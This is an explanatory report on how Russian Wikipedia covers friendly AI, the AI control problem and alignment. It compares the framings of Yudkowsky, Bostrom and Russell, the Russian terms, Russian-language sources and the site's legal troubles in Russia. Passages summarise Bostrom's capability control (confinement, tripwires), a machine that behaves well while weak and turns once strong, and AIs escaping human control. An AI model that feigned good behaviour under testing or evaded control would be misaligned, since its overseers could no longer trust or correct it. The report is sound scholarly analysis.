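# Russian Wikipedia's articles on friendly AI, the AI control problem and alignment

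## Russian Wikipedia and the three ideas its AI safety articles describe

Russian Wikipedia is the Russian-language edition of Wikipedia, the free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit. The Wikimedia Foundation, a US non-profit, owns it and hosts it at ru.wikipedia.org. The edition appeared in May 2001, among the first Wikipedias in languages other than English, according to *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025), which compares it with Ruwiki, an independently run copy launched in 2023. The paper gives a count of about 1.9 million article titles in June 2023, and by November 2026 the edition had about 2.13 million articles. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) puts the total across all languages at over 66 million in December 2025, with around 7 million in English, so roughly one Wikipedia article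 in thirty is in Russian.

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence, especially systems more capable than people, from doing serious harm. Its founding texts are in English, so anyone who writes about it for a Russian encyclopedia has to frame the subject by choosing whose definition to open with, whose examples to use and how to translate terms that have no settled Russian equivalent. The main framings come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell. All three think a very capable machine would be dangerous if it had the wrong goals, but they disagree about what would make it safe.

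### How an article comes about, and what its records show

An editor starts an article by writing it from scratch or translating one from another edition. Editors translated more than 47,000 of the Russian articles from English Wikipedia. Other people then add to the article, cut it and rearrange it. Visitors can edit most pages without an account (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022, *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*).

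Under English Wikipedia's verifiability policy, editors can add a statement to an article only if a reliable source has already published it, however sure they are that it is true. Even an engineer who understands alignment well needs a book, a paper or a news report to cite. Each language edition has its own community and rules, but *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024), a study of editors on the English edition, describes policies across editions as similar, though not identical. The English rules are therefore a fair guide to Russian practice, but the Russian rules may differ in detail.

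Every article has a public revision history that lists all its edits. According to Wikipedia's help page *Page history*, each entry gives the date and time, the editor's username or IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and, if the editor wrote one, a short summary of the change. Readers can open any old version or compare two, so they can find when a definition changed or a citation was added, and which account made the change.

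Wikipedia's help page *How to read an article history* gives researchers further ways to assess an article. Two users who take turns restoring their own versions are in an edit war, and their edit summaries usually show what they disagree about. Comparing today's text with that of a month or two ago gives a rough measure of stability, though the comparison tool sometimes misaligns paragraphs and makes trivial changes look huge. The page also warns, importantly for specialised subjects, that readers should judge an article written almost entirely by one person much as they would an article on someone's private website.

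Russian Wikipedia is also one of the 17 editions in which Tran and colleagues studied Flagged Revisions, software that lets trusted users review edits by newcomers and by people without accounts. In the usual set-up, the public sees the last version that a reviewer approved, so new edits can take a while to reach ordinary readers. The Russian community asked for pages to display the latest version instead, in a request on Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where Wikimedia's developers track software work. If the developers kept to that, readers could see an edit on the date it was made. Flagged Revisions gives reviewers no separate way to reject an edit. They revert the page to an earlier version, so their objections appear in the history as reverts.

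Every article has a talk page, where editors propose improvements and settle disputes over content, as McAndrew and Rothmann (2024) explain in *Talk Pages*, a guide for the University of Edinburgh. An empty talk page is weak evidence of agreement, because talk pages on obscure topics can go years without human activity, according to Wikipedia's help page *Introduction to talk pages*.

Neither record shows why people edited as they did. Summaries are optional and occasionally false, a username shows only who the editor claims to be, and several people may share one IP address. An article's apparent creation date may also be too late. When administrators delete a page, its history disappears from ordinary view, according to MozillaWiki's *Page history*, a handbook for the same kind of software, so the first visible edit may come after an earlier, deleted article. Trokhymovych and colleagues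 took their monthly page views from Wikimedia's traffic statistics, which count visits but don't show how many visitors read past the first paragraph or believed what they read.

### Friendly AI, the control problem and uncertain machines

The oldest of the three ideas is Friendly AI, which Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, set out for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defines it as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition has no upper limit on ability, because Yudkowsky expected machines to improve themselves quickly and far past human ability. The design therefore must not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since such measures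 would fail in the long term. The designer should also assume that nobody can constrain the AI by force, which leaves its goals as the only safeguard.

A list of approved actions would not be enough either. According to Yudkowsky, a perfectly Friendly AI would not need explicit instructions for every situation and would do the right thing even if a programmer had described it wrongly. To answer whose values should count, Yudkowsky later proposed coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. In *Метаэтические основания выравнивания искусственного интеллекта* (Metaethical Foundations of AI Alignment), the philosopher Ivan Snetkov (2025) doubts that this can work for a whole species. Snetkov argues that people's moral intuitions conflict and that some individuals might find the result unacceptable.

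An encyclopedia article follows Yudkowsky if it treats benevolent goals as the only lasting safeguard and dismisses confinement as a solution.

Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, posed the question more broadly in *Superintelligence* (2014). The control problem is how the people who build a machine far more intelligent than themselves could keep it from acting against their interests. Bostrom compares it to the trouble an employer has with an agent whose aims differ from the employer's. The machine, however, may behave well while it is weak and change course once it is strong, so good behavior in testing would prove little. Bostrom divides the possible remedies into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Capability control includes, for instance, cutting the system off from the outside world or installing tripwires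 that shut it down. Bostrom regards capability control as a temporary aid at best, which brings his argument close to Yudkowsky's, but he takes confinement seriously enough to examine it method by method.

That two-part classification is a better sign of an article's source than Bostrom's more famous contributions. One of those is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Another is the imagined machine that destroys humanity to make more paperclips. LessWrong, an online community that Yudkowsky founded, also includes the orthogonality thesis in its entry on friendly AI, as a reason to expect most superintelligences to be unfriendly, so an article could take the thesis from either author.

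Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks the mistake comes earlier, in giving machines a fixed objective at all. People leave things out when they state what they want, and a powerful optimiser will pursue the stated objective anyway. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes that a machine should instead aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from human behaviour.

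This uncertainty gives such a machine a reason to let itself be switched off. Suppose a plan has value *U* to its owner and the machine is uncertain of *U*. If it acts at once, the expected value is E[*U*]. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits for an owner who will allow the plan when *U* is positive and stop it otherwise, the expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)], which is at least as high as either alternative. With even odds that the plan is worth 10 or −6, acting yields 2 on average and waiting yields 5. A machine that was certain of *U* would gain nothing by waiting. The advantage also shrinks if the owner judges badly, which is a weakness because the proposal relies on human behaviour as evidence of what people want. Snetkov objects that behaviour is more than a goal-directed response to the task at hand and also depends on varied earlier mental processes.

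The distinctive idea in Russell's framing is a machine that defers to people because it is unsure what they want. A statement that AI should learn human values is too general to be evidence of his framing. Snetkov's summary of Russell describes a system that observes people and adjusts to their average preferences, which an editor could write from a dozen other sources. Citations also help date a passage, since one that cites *Human Compatible* cannot be older than 2019 and one that cites *Superintelligence* cannot be older than 2014.

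### The Russian terms

The Russian term for "friendly AI" is «дружественный искусственный интеллект». The adjective comes from the word for "friend", but Russian speakers mostly apply it to allied countries and user-friendly software, and would call a warm, sociable person «дружелюбный». The choice suits Yudkowsky's meaning rather well, because he did not have a copy of human friendship instincts in mind, and LessWrong's entry stresses that a Friendly AI need not be personable or even sentient. A Russian reader may still take the phrase to mean an AI that is easy to use.

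«Проблема контроля» looks like a word-for-word translation of "the control problem", but its emphasis is different. «Контроль» can mean power over something, as in English, but in everyday Russian it often means checking or inspection. The usual word for steering or managing is «управление». The phrase therefore suggests supervision and audits, which is a poor description of half of Bostrom's remedies, the ones that shape a system's motives. The term also doesn't distinguish Bostrom's idea from Russell's, since the subtitle of Russell's *Human Compatible* is *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*.

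Translators have had the most trouble with "alignment". The Russian word «выравнивание» means levelling a surface or lining up the margin of a text, and by itself it doesn't specify what the AI should line up with. Snetkov adds the English word in brackets and defines the task as making the goals and motivations of artificial systems match humanity's fundamental moral values. This is more demanding than a common English usage, in which an aligned system pursues whatever its makers or users intend. Snetkov also puts the adjective «выровненной» ("aligned") in quotation marks, perhaps because it still sounds odd in Russian.

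The sociologist Deviatko (2023), in *Проблема ориентации искусственного интеллекта на человеческие ценности*, uses «ориентация на человеческие ценности» (orientation towards human values). Because the term mentions values, a newcomer can understand it without explanation, although being oriented towards something is a looser requirement than matching it. The paper's keywords include another term, «совмещение», which suggests combining two things or laying one over the other. Anyone who searches Russian Wikipedia for only one of these terms could miss an article that uses another. The choice of term also doesn't reliably indicate the framing, since Snetkov discusses both Yudkowsky and Russell under «выравнивание».

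### An older title and a newer one

English terminology has also changed. According to a note above LessWrong's entry on friendly AI, the entry was last substantially updated in 2014, current research no longer uses the term, and "AI alignment" replaced it from around 2015. The Alignment Forum, a related site for researchers, carries the same note. An encyclopedia article with «дружественный искусственный интеллект» in its title may therefore be dated, and its structure may come from a period when Yudkowsky's writing dominated the subject.

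The term "friendly AI" may not show when a Russian article was written, because the term is still in use. *Towards Friendly AI* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews the idea under its old name, though it connects the idea with equitable and fair development and has "Human-AI Alignment" in its subtitle. A Russian editor could therefore have chosen the older term last year and cited a recent source. An article's text can also change while its title stays the same. English Wikipedia's article *Friendly artificial intelligence* dates from October 2003, but its opening now describes an AI that would "align with human interests" and a field concerned with keeping such an AI adequately constrained. Yudkowsky told designers in 2001 not to count on such constraints. A Russian article may have a different history from its English counterpart, and only its own dated revisions can establish when its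 wording was written.

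## What the articles and their edit records show

We could not find a readable copy of «Дружественный искусственный интеллект», or of any Russian Wikipedia article on existential risk from AI, the control problem or alignment, and we could not access their revision histories or talk pages. We therefore don't know when editors created these pages, whether the control problem and alignment have their own pages, whom the articles cite or whether anyone disputed them. We did find some evidence about three related articles, and old copies of the English article on friendly AI show how to date a translation once the Russian text is available.

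### Three neighbouring articles

BestRef, a website that lists the sources Wikipedia articles cite, has entries for three Russian pages close to the subject. One is «Инструментальная сходимость» (instrumental convergence), the idea that machines with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. BestRef's *Инструментальная сходимость (Russian Wikipedia)* lists a Huffington Post story from August 2014 about Oxford professor Bostrom's warning that AI might doom humanity within a century, so the passage that cites it cannot be older than that. One news story is too little to show that the article follows Bostrom, especially since the American researcher Steve Omohundro had described these "basic drives" in 2008.

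«Восстание машин» (machine uprising) has a more Russian set of references. According to BestRef's *Восстание машин (Russian Wikipedia)*, it cites a 1976 Soviet volume on the unpublished and unfinished stories of the Symbolist poet Valery Bryusov and a 2017 article on his dystopias, alongside material from *Nature* and the engineering body IEEE. An English article would be unlikely to cite the Bryusov volume, so a Russian-speaking editor probably wrote at least that part rather than translating it. The link to the volume has an archive date of 11 January 2024, so a person or a maintenance program edited the reference on or after that day.

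The third page, «Искусственный интеллект — надежды и опасения», has the Russian title of *Possible Minds*, a collection of essays on AI to which Russell contributed. BestRef's list for that page includes the American publications Kirkus Reviews, Booklist, Foreign Affairs and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette. Apparently an editor could rely on English-language reviews even when writing about a book available in Russian.

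*Using AI on the Russian Wikipedia* (VladimirPF, 2025) describes a debate among the edition's editors about text written by language models. The first significant discussion ran from 1 to 7 February 2023, after a user called Proeksad predicted that the edition would have to deal with generative models. This debate is not evidence of whether anyone contested the articles on AI safety.

### How to date a translation from English

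English Wikipedia's article on friendly AI dates from 28 October 2003, and its article *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* apparently dates from 2015. A Russian translation of either must be later than the original, though an article written from scratch in Russian could be earlier.

The English text on friendly AI has changed enough since then to narrow the range further. The Daily Omnivore's *Friendly AI* (2011) appears to reproduce the English article as it stood that October. It defines a friendly AI simply as an AI with "a positive rather than negative effect on humanity" and also applies the term to the field of knowledge needed to build one.

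The University of North Texas has an archived copy of Wikipedia's article with January 2013 in its web address, but the text is later, because it cites a Guardian piece retrieved on 17 September 2014. By then the opening described a "hypothetical artificial general intelligence", meaning a machine with broad abilities like a person's. Another copy, on a Budapest university's server, is undated, but it lists OpenAI among related topics, so it cannot be older than December 2015, when OpenAI's founders announced the organisation. Its opening matches that of Wikipedia (2018), which a blog reposted in August of that year.

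The table compares these two copies with the English article in 2026.

| Passage | Copy from September 2014 or later | Copy from December 2015 or later | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on humanity, in the opening | "positive rather than negative" | "positive" | "positive (benign)", or at least aligned with human interests |
| Friendly AI as part of the ethics of AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ryszard Michalski on the danger of alien minds | Yes | Yes | No |
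| Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman guardian | Yes | Yes | No |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | No | Yes | Yes |
| Section on oracles, AIs that only answer questions | No | Yes | No |
| Russell's three principles from *Human Compatible* | No | No | Yes |
| Boyles and Joaquin's 2019 criticism of friendly AI | No | No | Yes |
| Surname of the critic Alan Winfield | Winfeld | Winfeld | Winfield |

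Suppose the first version of a Russian article has the section on oracles, mentions the AI Nanny and calls the critic «Уинфелд», a transliteration of the misspelled surname. The section on oracles would suggest that the translator used an English text later than the 2014 copy, while the mention of the Nanny and the misspelling would suggest one earlier than the 2026 text. The English revision history would show the date of each change, and the translator's source should date from after editors added the section on oracles and before they removed the Nanny or corrected the name.

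The translator's source can be dated this way only from the first Russian version. If that version already included Russell's three principles, the source was no older than October 2019, when *Human Compatible* came out. If the principles appeared in a later revision, they would date that revision but not the translation. Missing passages are weaker evidence, because translators shorten texts and can work from an old copy long after the English article has changed.

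The date also affects the framing. In the 2014 copy, the term "friendly AI" and the detailed proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, are both Yudkowsky's. Bostrom appears in a quotation about giving a superintelligence human-friendly goals. Russell appears near the top, but only as co-author of a textbook that summarises Yudkowsky, so a Russian translation could name Russell in its first lines and still follow Yudkowsky throughout.

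The Budapest copy draws more on Bostrom. Its section on oracles cites *Superintelligence* for the idea of a machine confined to answering questions, and for the suggestion that several slightly different oracles could check one another's answers. This is capability control, so a Russian text translated from that version would mix Bostrom's framing with Yudkowsky's. A translation of the 2026 article would include Russell's principles but have no section on oracles.

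The English page on existential risk changed in a similar way. One copy of the article carries a warning notice, dated May 2018, that it reads like a personal essay or an original argument. Its opening presents human dominance over other species as a plain illustration of the danger. A later version introduces the same comparison with "One argument goes as follows" and adds that the plausibility of a catastrophe is widely debated. A Russian editor who translated the earlier version might have kept the confident wording and left out the notice, so Russian readers would not have known that English editors objected to the tone.

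## The Russian-language sources that editors can cite

Wikipedia's rules allow sources in any language, so a Russian editor can cite Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Russell in English. But more of the edition's readers can check a Russian source, and it gives the editor ready-made Russian terms.

Russian Wikipedia's rules on sources and neutrality are probably close to English Wikipedia's. The English guidelines favour sources that someone other than the author checked before publication, mostly peer-reviewed papers and books from established publishers. Editors there may cite a self-published text if its author is a recognised expert whom independent publishers have also published on the subject. Forum posts and other texts that anyone can put online usually don't qualify. Under the neutrality policy, editors are also supposed to cover views in proportion to their prominence in published work, so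 a good source alone doesn't justify giving a view much space.

### Translated books and essays

«Почему нам нужен дружественный ИИ» is the closest match to the title «Дружественный искусственный интеллект». It is Pavel Mokin's translation of Luke Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom's *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014). When the original was published, Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, and Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

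They argue that machines could overtake people quite suddenly. If computers keep getting faster before anyone works out the software for general intelligence, there may be enough cheap hardware to run a vast number of copies once it is finished. An AI that designs AI as well as its makers do could also improve itself, and each improvement would help it make the next. Such a machine would have reason to take the resources people depend on, even if its only goal was to prove a mathematical conjecture.

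Like Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Bostrom propose that designers build human values into the AI's utility function, the formula by which it ranks outcomes. They concede that cutting an AI off from the internet may help as an extra precaution during development. But people would then have to outwit a superhuman mind, and a less careful team would probably soon build another. An article that relied on this essay would combine Yudkowsky's solution with Bostrom's limited interest in confinement, but would include little of Russell's approach. Muehlhauser and Bostrom do ask how to extract a consistent utility function from inconsistent human behaviour, but their machine has no lasting uncertainty that would make it defer to people.

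The essay first appeared in *Think*, a philosophy journal for general readers, and Bostrom's website hosts the Russian version. Editors can safely cite it for what the two men believe, but it is a poor source on how important their institutes are, since it describes them as the two working most closely on the problem.

For the control problem, the best Russian source is the translation of *Superintelligence*, «Искусственный интеллект. Этапы. Угрозы. Стратегии». The Moscow publisher Mann, Ivanov and Ferber published S. Filin's translation in 2016, according to the bibliography of Sergeeva's *Философия Ника Бострома* (2020), a conference abstract by a master's student at Moscow State University. The Russian title uses "artificial intelligence" instead of "superintelligence", so a reader who sees only the footnote could mistake the book for a general introduction. An editor translating an English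 article can't just swap in the Russian edition, because the page numbers will differ.

Sergeeva also cites Alexey Turchin's Russian translation of Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. Her abstract is too slight to support much in an encyclopedia, but editors can use it to find these two translations.

Russell's *Human Compatible* has a Russian edition too. *New Translations of Human Compatible* (2021), a September announcement from his research centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, mentions Turkish, Korean, Japanese and Ukrainian translations but not a Russian one. A German bookseller now lists *Human Compatible* (2023) as a 438-page Russian e-book from Alpina Non-Fiction, and another shop's page for the book names the translator as Natalya Kiyachenko. Both give a publication date of May 2023, but the translation may be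 older. The German shop gives the same date, 3 May 2023, for Alpina's Russian edition of *Our Final Invention* (2023), James Barrat's book on the dangers of AI, so that could be the day the publisher's e-books went on sale there.

Russian editors can therefore cite Bostrom's and Russell's main books in translation, and under Wikipedia's rules these are better sources than anything on a community website. Like the essay, the books are sources for their authors' views, so an editor who wants to report how other scholars received those views needs other publications. Russian scholars sometimes cite the English originals instead, as Snetkov does with *Human Compatible* and Deviatko does with *Superintelligence*.

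### Volunteer translations

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, cover much more than friendly AI in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They divide the risks into malicious use, competitive races, accidents within organisations and AIs that escape human control. Under malicious use, for example, they discuss engineered pandemics and propose restricting access to dangerous models. Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's main arguments concern only the last of the four risks.

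Lesswrong.ru, a Russian-language community site, has «Обзор катастрофических рисков ИИ», a translation of an overview of catastrophic AI risks by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside. Its source page has 147 entries, including *Human Compatible* and *The Off-Switch Game*, the paper behind Russell's argument that an uncertain machine would let people switch it off. None of the entries is by Yudkowsky or Bostrom, so an editor who started from this overview could write a respectable article on AI risk that mentioned neither.

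The overview came out as a preprint and had no journal peer review, but editors could defend citing it because recognised experts wrote it. The translation is harder to defend because the page of sources lists no translator, and although readers can rate the translation there, nobody had. A shared Google document also contains a Russian text of the overview, but its opening lists only the original authors. Editors would be safest citing the English text and offering the Russian one as a reading aid, after comparing the relevant passage in both.

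Volunteers can work more carefully than this. A LessWrong notice, *Russian native speakers wanted as editors*, concerns a translation of Stuart Armstrong's short book *Smarter Than Us*. The organiser wanted editors who had not worked on the translation and asked each to translate the synopsis as a test. This resembles a publisher's process, but Wikipedia's editors would still have to decide whether an informal group counts as a publisher.

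Muehlhauser's *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (2013) is less promising as a Russian-language source. Its website has a Russian section, but Muehlhauser's bibliography there opens with a notice in Russian apologizing that the page is available only in English. The page about the book has a similar notice and credits translators into French and German but not Russian. Unless a Russian chapter turns up, editors should treat the book as an English source.

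### Whose values a machine should follow

Muehlhauser and Bostrom describe coherent extrapolated volition without naming it, and they give a good reason for it. If the ancient Greeks had built superhuman machines and made their own values the machines' final goal, slavery might never have ended. People today are probably wrong about some things too, so a machine that copied their values would preserve their mistakes. It could avoid this by working out what people would want if they knew more and were wiser. In Yudkowsky's version, the machine acts where the resulting wishes agree.

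Snetkov, who teaches at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, compares this to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. Because the method suits one person's beliefs, Snetkov doubts that it can work for a whole species. He also fears that equilibrium could become an end in itself, which would make it a less reliable sign of good values, as often happens when people turn a measure into a target.

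People's intuitions conflict, which is a strong objection to any plan that combines their present views. It has less force against Yudkowsky, who expects people to disagree now and hopes they would disagree less if they understood more. But nobody has shown that they would disagree less, and a machine that found little agreement would have little to act on. Snetkov's complaint that some individuals might find the result unacceptable is weaker, because people can reject a good result, as a Greek slave-owner would have rejected abolition.

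Snetkov describes Russell's principles as utilitarian, because the machine tries to maximise the satisfaction of human preferences. He warns that a machine that follows the majority could harm minorities. Averaging preferences also gives one produced by manipulative advertising the same weight as one someone has thought through. These are fair concerns about Russell's principles, although Snetkov leaves out the machine's uncertainty about what people want.

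Snetkov argues that designers can't escape the alignment problem by making AI neutral, because deciding to make it neutral is itself a moral choice.

His main addition is the "meta-problem of alignment". Even a machine that acts on human values may disappoint people, because they may expect different behaviour from machines than from one another. Designers therefore have to consider both people's values and their moral expectations of AI. Snetkov supports this with a 2015 experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues about sacrificing one person to save four. According to him, about half the participants thought the sacrifice unacceptable if a human chose it, while only 13% thought it could be right if an artificial agent did.

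Snetkov seems to have the second figure backwards. Malle's team reported that people expected robots, more than humans, to sacrifice one person for the good of many. The meta-problem still holds, since it depends only on the two standards being different. But an editor who copied his sentence would add a false claim to Wikipedia with a peer-reviewed citation.

Snetkov also distinguishes today's "weak" AI, which carries out tasks, from a future "strong" AI that sets its own final goals. He reasons that final goals rest on moral values, so a strong AI would have moral values, and the only question is which ones. This is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's paperclip machine, which Snetkov describes in a footnote, because its final goal has no moral content. Snetkov could reply that programmers gave the machine that goal, but he would still need to explain why a goal an AI sets for itself must be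 a moral one.

To choose the values, he turns to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and how anyone could know whether they are true. He assumes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what people think. He argues that if realism were false, users would have no moral reason to trust a machine's advice over their own convictions. This explains why designers might want realism to be true, but it isn't evidence for realism.

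For weak AI, Snetkov would collect people's moral intuitions through surveys and experiments and ask experts to settle the conflicts between them. The system would then apply the intuitions at different levels of generality, from a rule against lying in official documents, to honesty in communication, to a broad goal such as trust. For strong AI, he prefers moral naturalism, which looks for moral facts in human nature. His example is a Chinese study that linked traditional values to connections with the insula, a brain region. A brain scan might help to identify people with traditional values, but it can't show whether those values are right.

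Snetkov accepts much of the imported framing, including existential risk as a reason to work on alignment. He departs from it by proposing to study the intuitions of particular communities, such as Russian citizens, and use the results in AI policy. This proposal fits awkwardly with his definition of alignment, which refers to the values of humanity as a whole. He also worries that existing methods for combining principles with public opinion may favour Western ethical traditions.

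The paper has strong formal credentials. The journal received it in December 2024, dated the review May 2025 and accepted it in August 2025. Editors could cite it for criticism of Yudkowsky and, with more care, of Russell. The metaethical proposal is recent and comes from one author, so it would merit a sentence at most, attributed to him by name, until other scholars take it up.

Deviatko, in the journal *Социологические исследования* (Sociological Studies), is more critical of the older idea of control. She argues that popular beliefs about how people can control AI come from an earlier stage of technological change and overlook new imbalances of control that the digital revolution produced. She accepts value alignment, but interprets its principles more narrowly and adds a sociological justification for them. In her view, designers need empirical research on the norms people hold, which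 makes the sociology and social psychology of morality central to the problem.

One of the paper's keywords is "plurality of normative systems", meaning that people live under several sets of norms at once. This makes it difficult to extract a single set of values from humanity. Deviatko cites *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's chapter on global risk, but not Russell. She also cites a study of cooperation and morality in 60 societies and research on how people blame automated vehicles. Editors looking for criticism of Yudkowsky's idea could follow her reference to *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* (2011), by Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman. Her paper is a good scholarly source for a section on whose values AI should follow, and a less obvious one for how an AI might escape control.

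### Public warnings in an academy journal

Alexei Semenov, a mathematician and member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, reviews public statements of concern about AI in *Искусственный интеллект в обществе* ("Artificial Intelligence in Society", 2023). He considers these warnings unprecedented because they come from the field's own leaders rather than from environmentalists or peace campaigners, as he would expect. He thinks they are larger in scale than the warnings from the creators of nuclear weapons.

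The review covers the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. When the organisers later asked some of the letter's original backers what had happened since, apparently none reported that training had stopped, though some saw a connection between the letter and governments' new interest in regulation. Semenov also translates all of the Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement of May 2023, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He lists signatories such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Sam Altman. An editor could cite his paper for the Russian wording of the statement and as evidence that a senior Russian scientist thought it important.

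Semenov doesn't explain how AI could cause extinction. He doesn't mention Yudkowsky or Bostrom, and Russell appears only in the bibliography, as co-author of a 2015 research agenda. Semenov gives the technical debate one sentence, in which he calls a discussion at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind interesting and cites a LessWrong post. The post contains DeepMind researchers' opinions on arguments that advanced AI would lead to ruin.

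His own concern is the reliability of knowledge. Nobody built respect for truth or accurate quotation into large language models, he writes, so their output could contaminate science. This is close to an alignment problem. He would like generative AI to have automatic verification but says it is not yet clear how to build it. He puts more effort into a human remedy, in which experts would check publications and store them in Moscow State University's "Ark of Knowledge", and the public would reach them through an online encyclopedia that people write and review.

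The paper appeared in an academic journal, but its dates suggest a very quick review. The journal recorded both the submission and the revision on 30 October 2023 and accepted the paper on 1 November. Most of the web references have an access date of 31 October, so reviewers can have had the final text for little more than a day. Editors should therefore check the paper's details against the original statements, which are easy to find. Semenov also cites Russian Wikipedia in a passage about cochlear implants. Under English Wikipedia's rules, editors shouldn't use a source for material it took from Wikipedia, but this doesn't affect anything he writes about AI risk.

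## Access to the articles in Russia and the Ruwiki fork

People in Russia can read the articles on AI safety only if they can reach Wikipedia as a whole. Wikipedia encrypts its connections, so an internet provider can see that a customer is visiting the site but not which article they have opened. A provider that has to block one article therefore has to block them all. Russia briefly lost access to the whole encyclopedia this way in August 2015. In the three years before, officials had put more than 25 Russian articles, mainly about drugs and suicide, on a register of banned pages.

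Readers in Russia could use a VPN to get around a block on Wikipedia, but editors could not, because Wikipedia refuses edits from VPNs to keep out spammers. Kolomychenko (2026), in *What Will Happen if Russia Designates Wikipedia as "Undesirable?"*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the Kremlin had not blocked the site because a block would stop everyone in Russia from editing, and the authorities want Wikipedia to reflect their point of view. Early in the full-scale war in Ukraine, users noticed large numbers of edits from IP addresses that belonged to Russian state agencies. Kolomychenko's explanation is plausible, but it is an outside analyst's reading of official motives.

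A block on Russian Wikipedia in Russia would harm the writing of its AI safety articles more than the reading of them. According to Kolomychenko, the edition has about 45 million readers a month in Russia and a core of about 17,000 active contributors. Few of those contributors are likely to work on a subject as specialised as AI alignment. If the ones in Russia could no longer edit, corrections and new sources would have to come from Russian speakers abroad.

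### The loss of access on 28 August 2026

Wikipedia stopped opening for many people in Russia during the night before 28 August 2026. Users sent more than 500 complaints to two outage-tracking websites, according to The Moscow Times' *«Заблокирована». «Википедия» перестала открываться в России без VPN* (2026). Radio Svoboda's *У пользователей в России перестала открываться "Википедия"* (2026) adds that most of the complaints that morning came from Moscow and St Petersburg, and that the site still worked through a VPN. Wikipedia's servers were therefore probably running normally, with the fault somewhere between them and Russian users.

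Better evidence comes from OONI, which collects connection tests from volunteers' devices around the world. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian group called the Internet Protection Society, used its data to estimate that Wikipedia's availability had fallen to about 50%. He said Russia had apparently blocked the site, but warned that there were too few tests for a firm conclusion. According to The Moscow Times, by 9 a.m. Moscow time almost 100% of tests of the Russian edition and 75% of tests of the English one showed anomalies, which are signs of possible interference. The Russian figure later fell to 62%, so access had begun to recover.

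An anomaly can result from an ordinary network fault as well as from censorship, and no Russian authority announced a block. The problems also affected the English edition, so a single Russian article is unlikely to have been the cause.

It isn't clear when normal access returned, but the failure did not become a lasting block. In November journalists still described a block as a possibility, and on 1 December Kolomychenko wrote that the Kremlin had not blocked Wikipedia "until now".

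### The November fines

On 10 November the Tagansky District Court in Moscow fined the Wikimedia Foundation 15.2 million roubles for refusing to remove information banned in Russia. The case covered four charges, according to Lenta.ru's *Владельца «Википедии» оштрафовали в России на миллионы рублей* (2026).

The same court fined the foundation another 10.8 million roubles on 30 November. *Суд в Москве оштрафовал владельца «Википедии» на 10,8 млн рублей* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster RT, divides this into 3.8 million for failing to remove banned information and 7 million for a repeat offence. The fines from the two rulings total 26 million roubles. They may have little practical effect, since, according to Kolomychenko, the foundation appears to have ignored Russia's earlier demands and refused to pay the resulting fines.

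Neither news report identifies what the court wanted removed. Earlier cases mostly concerned the war in Ukraine. Meduza's *Wikipedia editors in Russia could face prosecution* (2026) describes repeated fines since the full-scale invasion over articles that officials say spread "false information" about it. Roskomnadzor, the state internet regulator, has demanded the removal of entries on the occupation of Bucha, the bombing of Mariupol and individual Russian military units. In 2022 officials banned two sections of the Russian article on Vladimir Putin.

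Members of parliament have made broader complaints. Nina Ostanina, who chairs the committee on the family, accused Wikipedia of a hostile interpretation of history and of contradicting traditional values. Oleg Matveychev, a deputy chair of the information policy committee, called it a weapon in the information war. AI safety does not come up in any of these complaints, and there is no evidence that the fines were related to it.

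### The prosecutors' warning

The more serious threat came on 19 November, between the two fines. The Prosecutor General's Office announced it had formally warned the Wikimedia Foundation that it could declare the foundation's activities "undesirable" in Russia. The office claimed to have established that the foundation was running a "targeted information campaign" to destabilise the country. According to Mediazona's *Citation incoming* (2026), prosecutors said the designation could follow if "destructive anti-Russian activity" continued.

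The prosecutors did not say which articles or actions they meant, and they published no evidence. The newspaper Argumenty i Fakty filed its story on the warning, *Нет русофобии* (2026), under keywords that include Bucha, "fakes" about the war and child pornography. The newspaper chose those keywords, so they are weak evidence of what the prosecutors meant.

None of the news reports on the warning includes a reply from the foundation. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia warns it could ban Wikimedia as 'undesirable organisation'* (2026) quotes the foundation's general position, from an FAQ page, that it does not decide what articles say or act as an editor. This matters for the prosecutors' condition because the foundation usually leaves decisions about content to the volunteers, who also set the editorial policies.

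The prosecutors had apparently not carried out the threat by 1 December, when Kolomychenko still treated the designation as a possibility.

### What "undesirable" status would mean

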